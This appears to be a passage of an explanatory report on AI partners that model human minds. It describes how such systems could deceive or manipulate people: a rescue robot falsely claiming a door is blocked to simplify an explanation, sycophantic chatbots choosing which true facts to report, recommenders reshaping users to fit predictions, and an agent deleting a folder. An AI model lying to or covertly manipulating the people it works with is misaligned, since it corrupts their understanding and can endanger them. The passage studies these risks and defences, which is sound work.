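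The guarantee covers only the average over many tasks, so the partner could do all its harm to a few unusual patients. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes a folder can't make up for it by behaving well on the next 99 tasks. The guarantee also requires a fixed set of possible answers and someone to reveal the right one after every task. Even then, the partner can avoid leaving out the right answer by giving a very long list, which may not help the doctor decide.

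### Using an accurate human model to manipulate

Even a perfect model of a person could make an AI partner more dangerous. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) argue that a robot with a model of its teammate's mind can learn to change her beliefs instead of changing the world. They argue that this requires no malice or misunderstanding, only that the robot put the team's result first.

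They imagine two rescuers searching a building after an earthquake. One takes a long route because rubble blocks several passages, and the other asks why. A full explanation would have to mention every blockage, but a single false statement that a certain door is blocked would explain the route just as well. Their earlier method of explaining plans compares the robot's model with the person's and corrects the person's until the plan makes sense to her. It allows only corrections that the robot believes. If a designer removes that rule to get shorter explanations, the method can produce lies.

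A robot that considers only the current plan may miss the harm in the lie. The lie leaves the teammate with a false model of the world, and if the ceiling starts to fall, she may run past the door that would have got her out.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about this and similar cases. Opinions were sharply divided, but most people were positive or neutral about most of the behaviours unless the teammate would find out. They were about as willing to accept a robot misleading a person as one person misleading another, and more willing to accept a robot being misled. The rescue was imaginary, and people might feel differently after a partner had lied to them.

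An AI system can manipulate people without its designer intending it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that systems can learn to manipulate from the human text they imitate. They describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, harm and covertness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of a recommender, which may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. If it did this, its model of them would appear increasingly accurate because it would be changing them to fit its predictions.

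Collins and colleagues accept that models of people are "inherently dual-use". One reply is that leaving out an explicit human model wouldn't remove the danger of manipulation. A system trained on ratings or clicks can learn what influences people without anyone designing a model of them, and its designers would find it harder to see what it had learned. With an explicit model, they can at least check the partner's assumptions about a user and forbid it to plan ways of making her believe things it judges false.

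That rule would stop the lie about the door, but not every kind of deception. The simulations of sycophantic chatbots showed that a partner can mislead people by choosing which true statements to report.

Another reply distinguishes manipulation from honest influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says persuasion can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate, whereas manipulation often hides its purpose or exploits weaknesses in her judgement. On this view, a partner may use what it knows about a cook's false beliefs to correct them, as long as she can see what it is doing and why. The paper presents an interface that points out manipulative tactics to the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* suggests that a system is less likely to influence people covertly if they understand how it works.

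Openness helps most when the person can act on it. Even a warned user in the chatbot simulations was not completely safe. A rescuer with a few seconds to choose an exit has no time to examine why her AI partner behaves as it does, so she depends on limits its designers set beforehand.
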